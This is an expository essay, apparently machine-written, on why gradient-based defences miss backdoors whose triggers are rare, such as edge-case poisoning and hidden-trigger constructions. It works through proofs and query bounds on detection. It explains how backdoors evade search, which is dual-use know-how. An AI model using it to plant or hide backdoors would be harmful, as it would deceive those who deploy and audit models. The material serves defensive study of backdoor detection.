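# Why gradient-based methods struggle to detect backdoors triggered by rare inputs

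## What a backdoor is and what a gradient can show about it

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs an attacker chooses. The network works normally on all other inputs, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on a set of test examples, doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, interfering with the training itself, or editing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People who rely on a model somebody else trained, or who train on data somebody else collected, have the most reason to worry. Many of their methods for finding backdoors use gradients. These methods compute how the network's output or error would respond to small changes, then follow or average the result. They work poorly on some backdoors, and a leading suspected cause is that the inputs that trigger those backdoors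 are rare.

In *Attack of the Tails*, for example, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to label planes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks, while still labelling other planes as planes. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes that include airplanes and trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so a user who tests the classifier on CIFAR-10's own test images will not see the fault.

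Let f be this classifier and g its clean counterpart, the classifier that the same training would have produced without the attacker. The *trigger* is the input, or the feature of an input, that sets off the backdoor. In this example, it is the airline's colours. The *trigger region* is the set of all inputs on which f and g differ. A Southwest plane that f still labels correctly is outside this region. In practice g is usually hypothetical, and using a real network in its place makes the region slightly less exact, because two networks trained without an attacker also disagree about some borderline photographs.

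The backdoor triggered by Southwest planes is an *edge-case backdoor*, one whose triggers are natural inputs that are rare in the data distribution. The same team built others from handwritten sevens in old Swedish church records, labelled as ones, and from positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative. Because the triggers are natural inputs, a user can set off such a backdoor by accident, for example by submitting an unaltered photo of a Southwest plane.

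Much of the work on detection developed around a different sort of trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that the US standards agency NIST (2025) counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes blended patterns, geometric warps and "semantic" triggers, which are natural attributes such as a pair of glasses. An airline's colours would also be a semantic trigger.

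The difference affects what we should expect a detector to find. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an early and influential detection method, defines a backdoor as a pattern that makes a network assign one particular label to arbitrary inputs when it is added to them. The definition expressly excludes a network that has only learned a wrong label for certain pictures, such as Obama's face labelled as Bill Gates. The Southwest plane is a doubtful case under this definition, and a tool that misses it has not failed at the job its designers set. The paper also distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

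### Trigger probability and poison fraction

The *trigger probability*, p, is the chance that an input to the model, drawn from a stated distribution, falls in the trigger region. The *poison fraction*, ε, is the share of training examples that teach the backdoor. The two are easy to confuse because both are small numbers about the same trigger.

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 pictures in a training set show Southwest planes labeled "truck", so ε is 1%. If one in 100,000 of the photographs users later submit shows a Southwest plane, and f mislabels every one of them, then p is 0.001%, a thousandth of ε. The gap can be even wider when the trigger is a patch, because hardly any ordinary photograph contains that exact patch.

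A trigger can also be common enough that p exceeds ε. In slides for a 2025 talk, Vassilev of NIST put the share of data that suffices for a poisoning attack at about 0.001%, or ten examples in a million. If the trigger in those ten examples were a common word, ordinary users would set it off every day, and p would far exceed ε. But according to NIST's glossary, an effective attack needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, since users would otherwise grow suspicious.

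Rarity also helps a backdoor survive training. When Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues gave some honest participants correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, the backdoor weakened. The same happened in all five tasks they tried. They think honest training on those inputs erases what the attacker taught the model. This seems right, and it would mean that honest training does little to correct a backdoor whose trigger seldom appears in honest data.

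Their paper also uses the letter p, but its formal definition of an edge-case set uses p as an upper bound on the probability of each single example. The trigger probability is the probability of the whole region, which can be much larger. For example, a thousand inputs with a probability of one in a million each make up a region with a probability of one in a thousand.

### The input gradient and the parameter gradient

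A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each variable changes while the others stay fixed. For a classifier with weights w, an input x and a label y, the quantity is usually the loss ℓ(w; x, y), which is large when the classifier gives y a low score.

The *input gradient*, ∇ₓℓ, measures how the loss changes as the input varies and the weights stay fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries. For a photograph of a frog with y set to "truck", the gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the classifier more likely to answer "truck". Repeatedly adjusting the pixels this way is gradient descent on the input, which trigger inversion uses to reconstruct a possible trigger.

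The *parameter gradient*, ∇_wℓ, measures how the loss on a fixed example changes as the weights vary. It has one entry per weight, often millions, and training moves the weights in small steps against it. Early in training, a Southwest plane labeled "truck" tends to have a large parameter gradient because the classifier still takes it for a plane. Once the classifier has learned the backdoor, the loss on that picture is close to zero, and its gradient usually is too. Whether a defender can detect the backdoor from this gradient can therefore depend on when in training they compute it.

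Both gradients are local, so the slopes at the frog describe how the classifier behaves near the frog. They carry information about Southwest planes only if the backdoor has also changed the classifier's behaviour near the frog, which has to be tested and can't be inferred from p. For example, a patch may have a p of practically zero, yet anyone can paste it onto any picture, so every ordinary picture has a triggered copy that differs from it in only a few pixels. A search that follows the input gradient from an ordinary picture soon leaves the ordinary distribution, so p affects where the search starts but doesn't determine where it can go. With an edge-case trigger, there may be no such short path from a frog to a triggered input.

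Rarity affects parameter gradients through ε, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. An average over the training set weights each example equally, so poisoned examples contribute a fraction ε of the terms, though some of those terms may be unusually large.

### Which task uses which gradient, and what the defender holds

Defenders use gradients in three kinds of work, and their access differs in each.

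| Task | Gradient | Defender normally holds | Defender normally lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a finished model for a trigger | Input gradient | The weights and a small set of clean examples | The training set and a clean reference model |
| Finding poisoned training examples | Parameter gradient of each example | The training set and control of the training | Examples known to be clean |
| Screening updates in shared training | Parameter gradients, accumulated over a participant's local training | The shared model and the participants' updates | The participants' data |

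The favourable case for defending a finished model is white-box access, which means access to the weights and internal activations as well as the outputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues assume this access and a set of correctly labelled samples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) gives the defender much the same, with a small clean set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. But a clean sample of CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so if those planes trigger the backdoor, the defender's clean data include no examples of the trigger.

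*SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes that the defender has a clean holdout set. Some work does not. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no samples and queries the model's final stage without reading its parameters or gradients. The defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) downloads a language model from a public repository but uses only its inputs and outputs. This is stricter than the situation requires, because the download includes the weights. The defender does lack the training data and the original weights to compare against.

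Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still estimate an input gradient, but doing so takes many queries. NIST describes how an attacker would do this, by querying the model on slightly altered inputs and estimating the slopes from the changes in its scores. Altering one pixel value at a time, an attacker would need more than 3,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture. Better methods exist, and NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind typically take under 1,000 queries in total. An estimated gradient, like an exact one, still describes only how the scores change near the input where it was taken.

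A clean reference model would help the defender most, because it would allow a direct comparison of f with g, but defenders rarely have one. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender knows roughly what the training data looked like and trains substitute models, some benign and some with backdoors. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues assume the defender has g itself, and still state as a proposition that, with high probability, no gradient-based algorithm can find a backdoor in a small enough region. Defenders can also examine a finished model without using gradients. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, treats statistical analysis of the weights as a detection method alongside trigger inversion.

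*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes defenders who have the training data and training algorithm from those who receive only the trained parameters. The first group has more to work with but may still not know which examples to trust. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, the defender controls the whole training process but has no additional samples and does not know whether the dataset contains any poison. Such a defender can compute a parameter gradient for each example and look for outliers. NIST reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when ε, the fraction of the data the attacker controls, is relatively large.

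Shared training, or federated learning, splits the data among many participants, who keep it to themselves. In each round, a server sends the current weights w to a few of them. Participant i trains on local data and sends back new weights wᵢ, and the server adds a weighted average of the differences wᵢ − w to the shared model. Each difference is the sum of many small gradient steps, so a server that screens updates is examining accumulated parameter gradients. The Southwest experiment had 200 participants, with ten active in each round. The poison fraction depends on whose data is counted, because Southwest planes can fill much of one attacker's dataset and still be a tiny share of all the training data. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server, so the server has no individual updates to screen.

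### Averages and Hoeffding's inequality

Whether a rare trigger leaves a visible mark on an average depends partly on how far averages stray by chance. A *concentration inequality* bounds the probability that an average of many random quantities lies far from its expected value. The one that matters most here is Hoeffding's, from the 1960s. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, each between 0 and 1, and let X̄ be their mean. Then for every t > 0,

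P(X̄ − E[X̄] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Scott and Zimmer (2014), in *Hoeffding's Inequality*, prove a version for sums, from which this one follows. For any s > 0, the excess (the sum minus its expectation) is at least nt exactly when exp(s × excess) is at least exp(snt), and Markov's inequality bounds the probability of that by E[exp(s × excess)] / exp(snt). Because the variables are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because each variable stays within an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

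For example, suppose we toss 100 fair coins, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. For the chance of 60 heads or more, n = 100 and t = 0.1, so the bound is exp(−2), or about 0.135. This is nearly five times the exact probability of 0.0284, which Musco (2024) gives in *COMPSCI 514* when comparing several such bounds. The bound shrinks quickly as n grows. For 600 heads or more in 1,000 tosses, it is exp(−20), or about two in a billion. Goel (2025) shows in *Concentration II* that the bound doubles when it covers deviations in either direction.

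Two features of the inequality limit its use against backdoors. It uses only the range of the variables, so it gives the same bound for a fair coin as for one that lands heads once in 100,000 tosses. After 1,000 tosses of the second coin, the bound guarantees with almost 99% confidence that the observed share of heads is within 0.05 of the true probability, which is too wide a margin to distinguish 0.00001 from zero. The inequality also requires independent draws. A thousand randomly sampled pictures meet this requirement, but the successive steps of a gradient search do not, because each step depends on the one before.

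If a defender starts a gradient-based search from a thousand ordinary photographs and finds no trigger, the model may be clean. Or it may label every Southwest plane a truck, and the search never came near an image of one from any of its starting points. How strongly the result suggests a clean model depends on the search's *detection power*, the chance that it raises an alarm when a backdoor of a stated kind is present. The defender can't learn that number from the clean result alone.

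## The argument that gradients vanish outside a tiny trigger region

The proposition that no gradient-based algorithm can find a backdoor in a small enough region rests on a short proof by example. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues describe two small networks meant to behave identically on almost all inputs. They argue that a gradient search has no gradient to follow unless it happens to start where the networks differ. A mistake in the proof makes the networks differ on half of all inputs instead of a tiny fraction. The mistake is easy to fix, but the corrected example covers fewer searches than the proposition's wording suggests.

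### Two neurons that differ only on bright pictures

The inputs are points x = (x₁, …, xₙ) whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Each input can represent a greyscale picture with n pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A handwritten digit in the common 28-by-28 format has n = 784. The data are uniform on the set of all such pictures, [0,1]ⁿ, so each pixel is equally likely to have any brightness, independently of the others, and a typical picture looks like television static.

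Each network is a single neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the pixels, subtracts a threshold and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Every weight is 1/n, so the weighted sum is just the picture's mean brightness, m(x). The neurons differ only in their thresholds:

g(x) = max(m(x) − 1, 0)

f(x) = max(m(x) − c, 0), with c below 1.

Here f is the backdoored network and g is the clean one. Wang and colleagues swap the letters, which doesn't affect the argument because it only compares the two networks.

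No picture has a mean brightness above 1, so g is zero everywhere. The backdoored neuron f is positive on pictures whose mean brightness exceeds c, which form the trigger region B, and zero on all others.

If a picture is darker than the threshold, f outputs zero, and the output stays zero when any pixel changes slightly, so the input gradient is zero in all n entries. The same is true of g, so f and g have the same value and gradient outside B. A gradient search moves by a multiple of the gradient, so a search that starts outside B never moves. Inside B, every entry of the gradient of f is 1/n, so a search that follows it brightens the whole picture until it is white, where f and g differ most.

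So the search succeeds only if it starts inside B. To finish the proof, Wang and colleagues need a random start to have almost no chance of landing there.

### The mistake in the threshold, and a repair

Wang and colleagues set c to 1/2, which gives B a probability of one half for every n. A uniform pixel has an expected brightness of 1/2, so the mean brightness of the picture does too, and by symmetry it is as likely to be above 1/2 as below. They incorrectly state that B has exponentially small probability by Hoeffding's inequality, with a bound of exp(−n/2).

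The threshold equals the expected value, so t in Hoeffding's inequality is 0 and the inequality gives exp(0) = 1, a bound that holds for any probability. Getting exp(−n/2) requires t = 1/2. That would be correct for c = 1, but with that threshold f and g are the same function, so there is no backdoor to find.

With c = 1/2, anyone could find this backdoor by accident, because at least one of ten random pictures falls in B with probability 1,023/1,024.

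The mistake is in the preprint that includes the full proof, and the copy of Wang and colleagues' paper in the US National Science Foundation's public archive has the same wording. In the more cautious version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings, Wang and colleagues call the region "vanishingly small" instead of exponentially small, give no threshold, and leave the proof to an appendix. None of the published reviews mentions the threshold. One reviewer called the proofs valid, and the meta-review describes the paper as "technically sound".

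Raising c to 3/4 repairs the proof. Now t = 1/4, and

P(B) ≤ exp(−2n × (1/4)²) = exp(−n/8).

For n = 784 this bound is exp(−98), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A computer that had tested a billion random pictures every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one in B. The bound is loose because it uses only each pixel's range, and the true probability is around 10⁻¹⁴¹. The two networks still differ on the all-white picture, where f is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and g is 0.

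Any threshold c between 1/2 and 1 would also work, with a bound of exp(−2n(c − 1/2)²) and a difference of 1 − c at the white corner. A higher threshold makes the region rarer and the difference smaller, but an attacker can enlarge the difference by multiplying the output by a constant, which leaves the region unchanged. The number of pixels matters more. At a threshold of 3/4, the bound is 0.29 for ten pixels and about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture.

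The repaired region is also a long way from a typical starting point. Static with 784 pixels nearly always has a mean brightness within a few hundredths of 1/2, so it has to gain about 1/4 to reach B. The shortest route raises every pixel by 1/4, which in ordinary Euclidean distance is

√(n × (1/4)²) = √n/4,

or 7 units for n = 784. The real figure is nearer 7.4, because a pixel that is already brighter than 3/4 can't rise by a full quarter. For comparison, two random pictures are about 11 units apart, and the black and white corners are 28 apart. If we count changed pixels instead, and turn the darkest ones white first, a typical picture needs about 230 changes out of 784. A small nudge to a random picture won't set off this backdoor.

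### What the repaired example covers

The proposition's "with high probability" refers to a random starting point. But people who run searches choose where to start, and many would try an all-white image early on. That image lies in B, and f returns 1/4 there while g returns 0, so a defender who starts with it finds the backdoor without computing a gradient. The example therefore shows that nearly all random starts fail on one particular backdoor, which is a weaker result than the proposition's claim that no gradient-based algorithm can find it.

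A defender with white-box access doesn't need to search either, because the single neuron's weights and threshold settle the question. The weights are all positive, so f must be largest on the all-white picture, where the mean brightness is 1, above the threshold of 3/4. A large network is much harder to analyze this way. The same paper proves that deciding whether a ReLU network matches a given function everywhere is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

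Even a gradient search from a typical picture works if it uses the gradient from one step earlier in the calculation. Before applying the ReLU, the neuron computes

z(x) = m(x) − 3/4.

The gradient of z is 1/n in every entry, at every picture. A typical picture starts with z near −1/4, and a search that follows this gradient brightens the picture steadily until z turns positive and the backdoor fires. Computing f requires computing z first, so the defender gets this gradient with almost no extra computation. The useful signal is present inside the model, but the final ReLU removes it from the output. This helps less in a deep network, which has thousands of such internal quantities, because the defender wouldn't know which to follow. However, most classifiers end in smooth scores instead of a hard zero, so their output may retain some signal.

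One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper also asked how strong the assumption of a uniform distribution was. It is very strong, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the pixels to be independent. In static, bright and dark pixels cancel out, so the mean brightness stays close to 1/2. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be bright or dark together. A photo of a white plane against a pale sky can easily have a mean brightness above 3/4, so a region that static would almost never reach may contain ordinary photographs.

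A backdoor can be detected efficiently even when the inputs are uniform. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of simple tests to it. For uniform inputs and trees of reasonable size, the paper gives a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't rely on following gradients. The two-neuron backdoor is hard to find because two conditions hold together: inputs rarely fall in its trigger region, and the search can use only the output and its slope.

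Another reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked whether the edge-case sets in the experiments have "exponentially small measure". They almost certainly don't. If only one photograph in 10⁴³ showed a Southwest plane, no user would ever submit one. At the rate of one in 100,000 imagined earlier, a service that receives a million photos a day would get about ten of Southwest planes. Gradient searches may still miss a backdoor with this trigger probability, but the repaired proposition can't explain why, because its odds come from a region dozens of orders of magnitude rarer.

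### A trigger drawn at random

The white-corner objection works because the example has a fixed trigger that the defender can guess. In a more careful version of the argument, the attacker chooses the trigger at random and keeps it secret.

Suppose an attacker chooses one of M non-overlapping regions uniformly at random and puts the backdoor there, and that outside this region the backdoored model f exactly matches the clean model g in its output, input gradient and anything else a search can obtain from a query. The search can start anywhere and choose each input based on all the earlier results. If it queries q inputs, the probability that any of them falls in the backdoored region is at most q/M.

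The search queries q inputs on the clean model g, and these fall in at most q of the M regions. On the backdoored model f, the search gets the same answers, and so makes the same queries, until it hits the chosen region. It can therefore hit that region only if one of the q inputs queried on g lies in it. Because the attacker chose the region at random, this has probability at most q/M. If the search makes random choices, the same bound holds for every possible sequence of those choices, and therefore on average.

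With M = 10¹² regions and q = 10⁹ queries, a search succeeds with probability at most one in a thousand, and an even chance of success requires 500 billion queries. Batching doesn't help, because a gradient averaged over 100 inputs counts as 100 queries. No search can beat this bound, and testing one input from a new region each time attains it when every input in the chosen region triggers the backdoor. If the search may also guess one untested region at the end, the bound becomes (q + 1)/M, which is practically the same.

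In the q/M argument, each failed query rules out only one region. If each query instead ruled out half of the remaining regions, 40 queries would be enough, since 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than 10¹². Gradient descent is useful in ordinary problems because each gradient does something like this, ruling out most directions at once.

The bound does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so it avoids the objection to uniform data. It depends on M, the number of places the defender has to consider, and not directly on the trigger probability p. A rare trigger is therefore hard to find by querying only if the defender can't narrow down what it might be. Suppose a defender knows that the trigger is the livery of one of 500 airlines and has a picture for each airline that would set off the backdoor if its livery were the trigger. Then 500 queries are enough, even if users submit a picture that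 sets off the backdoor only once in a century.

The two-neuron example can be randomised too. Let the attacker toss a coin for each pixel, with sᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and define

f(x) = max((1/n) Σ sᵢ(xᵢ − 1/2) − 1/4, 0).

The coin flips determine a random black-and-white pattern, and f is positive only on pictures that resemble it closely enough. If every coin lands heads, the pattern is all white and f is the repaired example again. The regions for similar patterns overlap, so the q/M bound doesn't apply directly. For any fixed picture, including the all-white one, the terms sᵢ(xᵢ − 1/2) are independent, have an expected value of zero and each stay within an interval of length 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability over the coin flips that the picture is in the trigger region is therefore at most exp(−n/8). By the same reasoning as before, q queries succeed with probability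 at most q × exp(−n/8). For 784 pixels and a billion queries, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. Unlike the original version, this bound holds for any choice of starting points and doesn't depend on uniform data.

The argument doesn't hold for a defender with white-box access. It relies on the model's outputs matching the clean model's outside the trigger region, so it covers only searches that use outputs and their gradients. A white-box defender can also inspect the signs of the weights and the gradient taken before the ReLU, both of which reveal the trigger pattern. Whether the argument applies to a particular search depends on which quantities the search uses.

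Something close to this condition can be proved for some backdoors. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Choi and Wu (2026) describe a backdoor whose trigger contains a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient series of queries to the model will find a triggering input. But they point out that somebody with the weights could see the part of the network that checks signatures.

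### Regions that are close to almost every input

In high dimensions, the mean brightness of static concentrates so tightly around 1/2 that very bright pictures are extremely rare, which makes the defender's job harder. But the same concentration also brings less extreme regions closer to typical static, which helps the defender.

In static pictures with n = 784 pixels, the mean brightness has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n), or about 0.01, so the brightest 1% have a mean above roughly 0.524. Brightening every pixel of a typical picture by 0.024, which would be hard to see, moves it into this group. The Euclidean distance moved is about 0.67, compared with 7 for the repaired region. This distance stays the same as n grows, because the brightening needed per pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the length of a uniform change of fixed size per pixel grows in proportion to √n.

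Something similar holds for regions of any shape. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that in many high-dimensional spaces, a set of moderate probability lies close to almost every point, a property called *concentration of measure*. They were studying adversarial examples, so their set was the region where a classifier makes mistakes, but they note that the results hold for any undesired region, and a trigger region is one.

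A space is concentrated if every set with probability at least one half comes within distance b of all but a small fraction α of the space. Let S be a region of such a space with probability greater than α. If at least half of all points were farther than b from S, that half would come within b of all but a fraction α of the space. But it would not come within b of any point in S, which has probability greater than α, so this is a contradiction. More than half of all points therefore lie within b of S. Applying the definition to this majority shows that all but a fraction α of the space lies within 2b of S.

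For inputs with independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality of the mathematician Michel Talagrand that gives actual numbers. Let S have probability p, and let S_b be the set of inputs that can reach S by changing at most b coordinates. Then

P(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n)/p.

For pictures with 784 independent pixels, the inequality gives the following numbers of changes.

| Trigger probability p | Changes that are enough for 99% of pictures |
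|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 113 |
| 1 in a billion | 141 |
| 10⁻⁴³ | 286 |

The number of changes grows slowly as the trigger becomes rarer, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of 1/p. It also becomes a smaller share of the picture as the picture gets larger. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, and for a trigger probability of one in 100,000, changing about 1,560 of them, or 1%, is enough.

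The figures in the table are upper limits, and a region can be much closer than they suggest. For example, a trigger that requires nine particular pixels to be brighter than 0.99 has probability 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸, under uniform data. Talagrand's inequality gives an upper limit of about 190 changes for a region this rare, but changing those nine pixels is enough to activate the trigger from any image. The region in the repaired example happens to be both rare and distant, so it is easy to blame its rarity for difficulties that its distance also causes.

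A region can be close to an input and still be hard to find from there. In the example of the brightest 1%, a neuron with a threshold of 0.524 has zero gradient on all other pictures, including those that fall just short. A step of length 0.67 is enough to reach the region if it brightens all pixels equally. A random step of the same length typically changes the brightness by about a twenty-eighth of the required amount, and it is as likely to darken the picture as to brighten it. The theorems on nearby sets guarantee that a short path exists but do not specify its direction.

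Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, addressed how to find the path. They proved that, for inputs with independent coordinates, an algorithm can find a nearby point of the set by changing on the order of √n coordinates. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows only moderately with n. The algorithm uses no gradients, only queries to the classifier and the correct labels, and samples from the input distribution.

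The guarantee is for a set whose probability stays constant as n grows. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody can let the probability shrink a little, but it must stay well above log n/√n if the changes are to remain a small share of the input. For 784 pixels, that expression is already about 0.24. A defender could find a trigger region that large by testing a handful of random inputs, and would need the algorithm only to find a triggered input near a particular picture. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a trigger that appears once in 100,000 inputs.

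These results may not carry over to real data. Choi and Wu apply Talagrand's inequality to a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, and conclude that almost every input is within about √n changes of an error. They add that the inequality needs independent coordinates and that more general distributions are a separate question. Mahloujifar and colleagues also left it to future work to determine whether natural images are concentrated in this sense. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so a defender can't use the 7 units to the repaired region or the 113 changes in the table to work out how far an ordinary photo of a frog is from the nearest input that the classifier would treat as a Southwest plane.

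## How the signal shrinks with trigger probability, and how many samples that demands

Large networks usually have some gradient everywhere, unlike the backdoored neuron in the two-neuron example, and many defences average this gradient over a large set of inputs to look for a backdoor. The trigger probability p limits how much the trigger region can add to the average, so a rarer trigger adds less and a defender needs more inputs to detect it.

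### The most a rare region can add to an average

Let v(x) be the gradient at input x, either an input gradient or a parameter gradient. Let G be its root-mean-square length, so that G² = E‖v(x)‖² over the distribution from which the defender draws. Let 1_B(x) equal 1 when x is in the trigger region B and 0 otherwise. The part of the average gradient that comes from triggered inputs is then

c(B) = E[1_B(x) v(x)].

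The length of an average is at most the average length, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the product of the root mean squares. Together they give

‖c(B)‖ ≤ E[1_B(x) ‖v(x)‖] ≤ √E[1_B(x)²] × √E‖v(x)‖² = √p × G.

For p = 10⁻⁶, the region B contributes at most G/1,000. It reaches that limit only if the gradient is zero on every ordinary input and has length 1,000G and the same direction on every triggered input. If gradients inside B are about as long as gradients elsewhere, B contributes at most about pG, or a millionth of G.

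A similar figure holds on average when the trigger could be in any of many places. Suppose 1/p regions, each of probability p, divide up the whole input space, and v is the same function whichever region the attacker picks. Bessel's inequality, a version of Pythagoras's theorem for functions, limits how much all these regions can contribute together. It applies to functions e₁, e₂, … that each have a mean square of 1, where the average product of any two is zero. For any other function u, the squares of the averages E[eᵢu] then add up to at most E[u²]. The functions eᵢ = 1_{Bᵢ}/√p qualify, because no input lies in two regions. Applying the inequality to each entry of v and adding up the entries gives

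Σᵢ ‖E[eᵢv]‖² ≤ G², and therefore Σᵢ ‖c(Bᵢ)‖² ≤ pG².

The mean squared contribution over the 1/p regions is at most p²G², so the root-mean-square contribution is at most pG. With a million regions, one can still contribute the full G/1,000, but only if the others contribute nothing.

If a defender has narrowed the possibilities to M regions, the figure rises to √(p/M) × G. For 500 airline liveries, each with a probability of one in a million, it is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ G, or 45 times the figure for a million regions.

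In these formulas, p is the trigger's probability under whatever distribution the defender averages over. For the training set, p is the poison fraction ε. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned, they can contribute up to G/10, or about G/100 if their gradients all point the same way and have the usual length. A defender may be able to detect a contribution of that size.

### A theorem about learning, and what carries over to detection

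*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses Bessel's inequality to explain why gradient descent struggles to learn some simple functions. Its main example is parity. Each input is a string of d zeros and ones, drawn uniformly at random, and the label depends on a hidden subset of the d positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. There are 2^d possible subsets, and any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs.

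The theorem concerns a family H of target functions, one of which, h, supplies the labels. Let F_h(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w when h is the target. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each target has a mean square of at most 1, and the average product of any two different targets is zero.
- The gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights has a root-mean-square length of at most G.
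- The loss is either the squared loss or a classification loss whose slope never exceeds 1, with targets that take only the values +1 and −1.

If h is a random member of H, then at any fixed w

E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖² ≤ G²/|H|.

So when the family is large, the gradient is nearly the same whichever target supplied the labels. For the squared loss, this follows from writing the gradient of the average loss as E[(N(x) − h(x)) v(x)], where N(x) is the network's output and v(x) is the gradient of that output. The term with N(x) doesn't depend on h. By Bessel's inequality, the squared length of the other term, E[h(x) v(x)], sums to at most G² over the whole family, so it averages at most G²/|H|.

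For parities with d = 30, the family has about a billion members, so the gradient typically lies within G/32,768 of a value that doesn't depend on the secret positions. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it lies more than G/1,000 away is less than one in a thousand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this experimentally by training a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units. At around d = 30, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

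The theorem covers a random member of the family, so a particular member may be easy to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all d positions. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out that bounds of this kind imply only that each algorithm fails on some parity. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they prove that gradient descent with added noise fails on every fixed parity above a certain size. The same caution applies to backdoors, because a bound averaged over a million regions may not hold for the one the attacker used.

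The theorem requires the average product of any two targets to be zero, so it doesn't apply directly to backdoored labellings, which are too similar. Let h₀ be the clean labelling, with values +1 and −1, and let hᵢ reverse it on region Bᵢ. Two backdoored labellings differ only on their two small regions, so their average product is 1 − 4p. The proof still works for the differences hᵢ − h₀, because the average product of any two is zero. With the squared loss and 1/p regions, replacing h₀ by hᵢ changes the average gradient by a typical length of at most 2pG, which is 2 × 10⁻⁶ G for a million regions. The theorem's bound for a million unrelated targets is G/1,000. This is 500 times as large because unrelated targets disagree on half of all inputs, while backdoored labellings disagree on almost none.

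This calculation keeps the weights fixed while the backdoor varies. That fits a defender who computes gradients on a suspect training set using randomly initialised weights, or weights from before the attack. In a finished backdoored model, the weights depend on the backdoor, so the calculation doesn't apply. The √p bound still holds there, but it covers only the inputs in B. Two networks can give the same output on an ordinary photograph and still have different parameter gradients there, because they can compute that output in different ways. The trigger's rarity doesn't limit how large that difference can be. Input gradients can't differ in this way if the networks agree throughout a neighbourhood of the photograph, because their slopes there must also be the same.

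The theorem is also about exact averages over all inputs. In practice, a defender works with a finite sample and rounded numbers, which add noise and usually make detection harder. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) argues that this noise completely hides an exponentially small signal.

Individual gradients can contain much more information than their average. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. They also show that gradient descent learns parities efficiently with small enough batches and a carefully chosen initial network.

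*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how batch size b and rounding error ρ together limit what gradient descent can learn. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any learning method that works from samples. With ρ = 1/1,024, that allows batches of up to 127 examples. Once b is well above 1/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a method that receives only approximate averages. The imitation result relies on networks built for the purpose, whereas a defender has to take the network as it is. Still, it traces the loss of information to the combination of averaging and rounding rather than to gradients themselves.

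### How many draws it takes to see one triggered input

Suppose a defender draws inputs independently, each with probability p of containing the trigger, and recognises a triggered input when it appears. The chance that N draws all miss the trigger region is (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−pN). This bound falls to 5% at N = ln(20)/p, so about 3/p draws are enough to see at least one triggered input with 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives 2,996 draws for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. For p = 10⁻⁶, 95% confidence takes about 3 million draws.

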